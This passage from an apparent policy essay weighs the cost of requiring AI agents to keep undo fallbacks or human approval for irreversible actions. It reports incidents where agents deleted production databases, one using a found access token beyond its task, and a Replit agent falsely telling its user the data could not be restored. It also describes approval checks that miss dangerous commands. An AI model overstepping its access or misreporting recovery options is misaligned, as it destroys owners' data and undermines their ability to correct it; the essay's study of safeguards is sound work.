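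Six models handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and their completed tasks were scored between 0 and 1. The average score rose in only 8 of the 18 pairings of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. The largest loss was on the shop tasks, where the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

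A likely reason is that customers often want actions that can't be undone. If a customer asks for an irreversible change to an order, blocking the change means failing the task. Weaker agents make more mistakes, so more of their blocked calls would have been wrong anyway. Kang and colleagues offer this only as a possible interpretation. They also point out that the score doesn't measure how much harm the blocks prevented, so the tests show the strict rule's drawbacks much better than its benefits.

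### What snapshots can't bring back

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It doesn't recall sent messages or refund payments. But when the agent goes back, it reads the results of earlier calls from a log instead of repeating the calls, so it doesn't send the same message twice.

Holding actions back also protects only until they are released. If Atomix holds two emails and the second fails after the first has gone out, it can record what happened but can't recall the first. The reservations in the travel example have a similar weakness, because Atomix makes them immediately. The hotel may turn another guest away before the final check, and cancelling the booking later doesn't undo that.

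The problem also arises when users change their minds. In *Revisable by Design*, users interrupted an agent with new instructions that contradicted its earlier actions. Going back to just before the first conflicting action gave results as good as starting over, and the agent discarded about a fifteenth as many steps. But if a conflicting action is irreversible, no method can fully satisfy the new instructions, and better planning doesn't help at that point. It does help to give tools a way to cancel, or to arrange the work so that the irreversible step comes last.

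Undoing an agent's changes to a shared file or database can also erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a document, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the snapshot from before the agent's edit. This removed both changes. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the second writer's text when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so comparing it with the snapshot would not have revealed the lost row.

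In the replay of recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi also tested how often snapshots could replace approvals. Of 59 calls that added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for a private snapshot and exact undo. Only one of those 15 was in a run without an attack, so snapshots reduced the approval requests in such runs from 1,904 to 1,903.

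## Would the requirement make AI agents uncompetitive, and would developers relax it?

Snapshots take an agent so little time that a rule requiring only snapshots would hardly affect competition. But snapshots can't reverse payments, messages and some other actions, so a strict requirement to keep a fallback at every step would forbid them. In practice, a developer either lets the agent go ahead or makes it wait for someone's approval, which adds a person's judgement before the action but doesn't create a fallback. The effect on competition therefore depends mostly on how often tasks include such actions and how much the wait reduces the agent's usefulness.

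### The case that it would

Some tasks are valuable only because they end in an irreversible act. An agent that prepares a payment, an announcement or a software release but can't complete it leaves the customer to do the last step. When Kang and colleagues blocked the calls their program couldn't reverse, one strong model's score on shop tasks fell by more than half.

Waiting for approval can also remove most of an agent's speed advantage. Suppose an agent settles a complaint in 2 minutes and a person takes 15. If the agent has to wait 10 minutes for a supervisor to approve a refund, it takes 12 minutes, only 3 fewer than the person. The agent can work on other complaints while it waits, but someone still has to read the requests. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer can read 120 an hour, so a company whose agents issue 1,200 refunds an hour needs ten reviewers.

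A rival without the rule could offer the same service faster and with fewer staff. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of the difference. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode replaces most requests for approval with an automated check. Among business customers that adopted it, auto mode users shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). But the users chose the mode themselves, and the busiest programmers may have been the most eager to switch.

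### The case that it wouldn't

Only a small share of an agent's calls are irreversible, so most of its work can go ahead without a wait. Better tools can reduce the interruptions further. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system built for coding agents. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate.

A fallback may also let people give an agent more to do. miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* points out that many people won't let an agent send email because the harm from one bad message could outweigh what the agent saves them. If the agent's messages are held as drafts for review, they may be willing to give it full access to the mailbox. An agent with broad access and a review step could be more useful than one with narrow access and no review. This is plausible, but the essay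 offers no measurements.

Customers might pay for a fallback, and insurers might charge less to cover an agent that has one. So far, some large customers have preferred speed. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. At Adobe and Nuro, agents in auto mode no longer need approvals while they work, but engineers still review their finished pull requests before the changes take effect.

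### Which tasks would lose most

| Task | Where the irreversible act comes | What a wait for approval would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing software | At the end, on release | Little, since many teams already review code |
| Preparing a report | At the end, on sending | Usually little |
| Refunds and order changes | In many of the tasks | A customer's time, and a reviewer's |
| Negotiating by email | At every message | A delay in every exchange |
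| Responding to an outage | In the middle, under time pressure | More damage while the agent waits |
| Fast trading | At every trade | Most of the value |

The case that the rule makes agents uncompetitive is strong in the last three rows. An agent negotiating by email can't save its messages for the end, because each one depends on the reply to the previous one. During an outage, the damage may grow faster than anyone can approve the repairs. In trading, a rival that doesn't wait gets the better price.

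It is much weaker for software, which made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. Changes to a private copy of the code don't affect users until someone releases them, so the agent can work for hours with a fallback at every step. Customers also have the clearest reason to pay for a fallback when the agent works on something they own and couldn't easily replace, such as a database.

Refunds fall in between. A shop could let agents issue small refunds immediately and hold large ones, accepting that it won't get some of the small ones back.

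### What the developer gains from a fallback

The break-even condition in the first section, $pD > c$, compares the whole benefit of a fallback with its whole cost. A developer usually bears only a share $s$ of the loss, while customers and outsiders bear the rest. If it considers only its own money, it keeps the fallback when

$$s\,p\,D > c .$$

Suppose an agent fails badly in 0.1% of runs, a fallback prevents a $20,000 loss each time, and keeping it available costs $5 per run. The fallback then saves society an average of $20 per run for $5. A developer that bears 10% of the losses saves only $2 per run, so it drops the fallback. Over a million runs, dropping it makes the developer $3 million better off and everyone else $18 million worse off. The developer would keep the fallback only if it bore more than 25% of the losses.

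| Change to the example | Developer's gain per run | Developer's cost per run | Keeps the fallback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2 | $5 | No |
| Courts make the developer pay half the loss | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| The same, with insurance at a flat premium | $0 | $5 | No |
| The same, with $10 off the premium for a fallback | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| Customers pay $4 more for a run with a fallback | $6 | $5 | Yes |
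| A regulator's penalties average $4 for a run without one | $6 | $5 | Yes |

Liability gives developers a reason to keep a fallback, but insurance can remove it. If the premium is the same with and without a fallback, the insurer pays for the failures and the developer saves nothing by preventing them. To preserve the incentive, the insurer has to inspect the fallback and set the premium accordingly.

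Customer demand for a fallback depends on what customers know. Suppose customers bear 60% of the loss from a failure and outsiders bear 30%. The fallback is then worth $12 per run to customers, and the developer needs only a little over $3 from them to keep it. But if customers think failures are ten times rarer than they are, they will pay at most $1.20, which is less than the developer needs. Customers also need a way to tell whether the fallback works, which is hard to judge before the first failure.

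A rule that applies to every developer helps when most of the cost is business lost to rivals. Suppose the fallback itself costs $1 per run, and the other $4 is profit the developer loses because customers prefer a faster agent. If every developer keeps a fallback, nobody loses that $4, and each spends $1 to avoid $2 in losses, so all are better off than if none had a fallback. But a developer that dropped its fallback while the others kept theirs would gain $3 per run, because it would save $1 and take $4 in profit from rivals while adding only $2 to its own losses. The expected penalty for dropping the fallback therefore has to exceed $3 per run. If inspectors check one run in a thousand, the fine has to exceed $3,000.

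The benefit $D$ may be smaller than a developer expects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents trying to answer research questions. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. If the fallback in the example worked in the same proportion of failures, it would save about $7.40 per run instead of $20, and the developer would keep it only if they bore at least 68% of the loss. The proportion may be quite different for deleted files or databases. The figures also depend on the judgment of a language model, Claude, which assessed the runs.

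The fallback's cost matters just as much. If it costs 5 cents per run, even a developer that bears 0.3% of the $20,000 loss will keep it. Under this model, developers will therefore keep cheap snapshots and drop expensive approvals first.

### How users and developers have relaxed approvals

Experienced users require fewer approvals. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may reflect people changing a setting they never liked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

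The experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Interrupting works well when the agent takes a wrong approach to a long task, but it can't stop a deletion that takes a second.

People were also less involved in complex tasks, where 67% of tool calls showed some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It argues against laws that would require approval for every action. Such laws would also make its own product slower to use.

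In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It had found that users approved 97% of requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. Large organisations had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

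To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If these rates applied to the example above, human approval would cost $5 per run and save $2.72, so even a developer that bore the whole loss could reasonably drop it. The automated check would save $17.80. But the testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a real database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result.

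In an earlier test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

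All these figures concern approvals, so they are only indirect evidence about fallbacks. A user may have good backups or none, whether or not they approve each command. Auto mode relies partly on a fallback. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that the user can review those edits through version control. It provides no fallback for other actions, so if the check misses a dangerous command, the command takes effect.

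### Agents that destroyed data

Several accidents in 2025 and 2026 show more directly what happens when a fallback is missing. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The fallback existed, but an agent that wrongly believed there was none could not have used it.

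In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent found an access token on a developer's computer and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the hosting company. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so the one command removed both. The deletion led to a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

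Railway already had a fallback for this mistake, but only for people who used its website. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, explains that a customer who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same command sent by a program took effect at once. A Railway employee also said publicly, in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, that deletion by a program was immediate and permanent. The employee was replying to another customer, who had lost a volume 12 days before the PocketOS case became public.

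Railway eventually recovered the PocketOS data, extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs, and began delaying the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the agent's deletion as the reason for the change. Under the model, Railway probably acted when it did because the publicity had raised its share of the loss. Before that, customers bore nearly all of the loss, so Railway had little reason to act. The new delay uses some of Railway's storage and doesn't slow customers' programs.

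Owners who bear the whole loss have made similar changes. Alexey Grigorev let a Claude Code agent manage the servers of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, and the agent deleted the production database. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within a day. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and removed safety checks, and he later told Fortune (2026) that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, he then added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion but changed nothing about the agent.

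Other owners were less lucky. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. In October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its premiere. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, the backup had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster blamed human error and denied that an agent had acted on its own.

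Some toolmakers have removed dangerous commands. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announced that version 8 of Prisma, a popular database tool, would have no reset command, because agents kept using it to wipe live databases. Everyone loses the convenience of that command, including programmers who only wanted to clear a test database.

Users also switch protections off. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted people's files. The head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated and said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access, without an isolated environment or an automatic review of its actions (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

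Nobody knows how common such accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but we can't calculate a failure rate without the number of runs. People are also more likely to report a dramatic loss than a quick recovery. The cases are more useful for showing how people respond. Railway added a delay, Grigorev added backups and protection against deletion, and Prisma removed a command. None of these changes required a person to approve every action.

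### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Companies have also loosened safety commitments because of competition. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, set out the protections the company would need before its models reached each new level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

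The new policy argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic also told reporters that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This is the common-rule problem from the model, in which a company that pauses alone falls behind while the whole world shares the benefit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accordingly opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

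For agents, this is indirect evidence, because the commitment was about pausing model development, not undoing an agent's actions. A company that paused could lose its place among the leading developers, while a snapshot takes a fraction of a second. The change makes it more likely that developers would drop a burdensome rule that their rivals don't follow, but it is little evidence about a rule that imposes only a small burden. In aviation, regulators allowed longer diversions after engines had become more reliable, whereas Anthropic mainly cited its competitors and the lack of regulation for its change.

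### Partial forms of the rule

A developer could require a fallback or an approval only for high-stakes actions. This reduces interruptions, but it works only as well as the system recognises which actions are high-stakes. In their replay of recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi tested a policy that asked for approval only before high-severity actions. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it made 1,087 requests, compared with 1,895 for asking before every change. But it would have stopped only 9 of the 29 harmful actions, while asking before every change would have stopped 18. An action can also be severe even if it is reversible. An agent that cancels a surgery appointment can book another one, but the patient may have been harmed by then.

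Another option is to cap the loss that an agent can cause before the next check. Suppose an agent makes payments of $50 that nobody can recover. A check costs $2. At each payment there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something goes wrong, after which every payment is lost until the next check. If someone checks after every $n$ payments, the average cost per payment is about

$$\frac{2}{n}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 50\times\frac{n}{2}.$$

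The first term is the cost of checking, and the second is the expected loss, since an error starts on average halfway between two checks. The total is lowest at about 28 payments, or a cap of $1,400. The cost per payment is then about 14 cents, compared with $2 when every payment is checked and about $1 when a check follows every 400 payments.

The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together. If a thousand copies share the same fault and each has its own $1,400 cap, they could lose $1.4 million before anyone checks. A cap is also hard to set for losses without a clear price, such as a leaked password or an insulting email.

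Restricting an agent's access can limit the damage it can do without extra checks. The token the agent used at PocketOS gave access to everything in the customer's account. Abdelwahab notes that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. A token for the test environment only would have prevented the same mistake from reaching the live database.

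A developer could also save the irreversible actions for the end and put them through a single check. In miclchen's version, reading and other harmless actions go ahead immediately. Emails, calendar invitations and similar actions wait in a queue, and the most dangerous actions each need separate approval. The essay describes a recruiting agent that ends an hour's work with 17 actions in the queue, including eight replies to candidates and three interview invitations. The agent had also tried to delete a candidate's file, which the system held for separate approval. By miclchen's rough estimate, a person could review the batch in 3 to 5 minutes, or about 5 to 8% of the agent's working time.

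People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. In Claude Code, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about the approach rather than safety, so a reviewer could still miss one bad email among 17 good ones.

A check at the end can use the record of the whole run. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent reviewer, whether a person or another model, might have noticed this evidence, but would have had to look beyond the queued actions, as with the leaked key in the previous section.

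Grouping actions for review suits work such as preparing reports or paying a week's invoices, but it can confuse an agent that believes it has already sent its messages. If a recruiting agent writes a follow-up while its first email is still in the queue, the reviewer has to notice that the two are connected and approve or reject them together. Grouping doesn't suit a negotiation, so the developer has to either approve each message or let the agent send messages within some limit.
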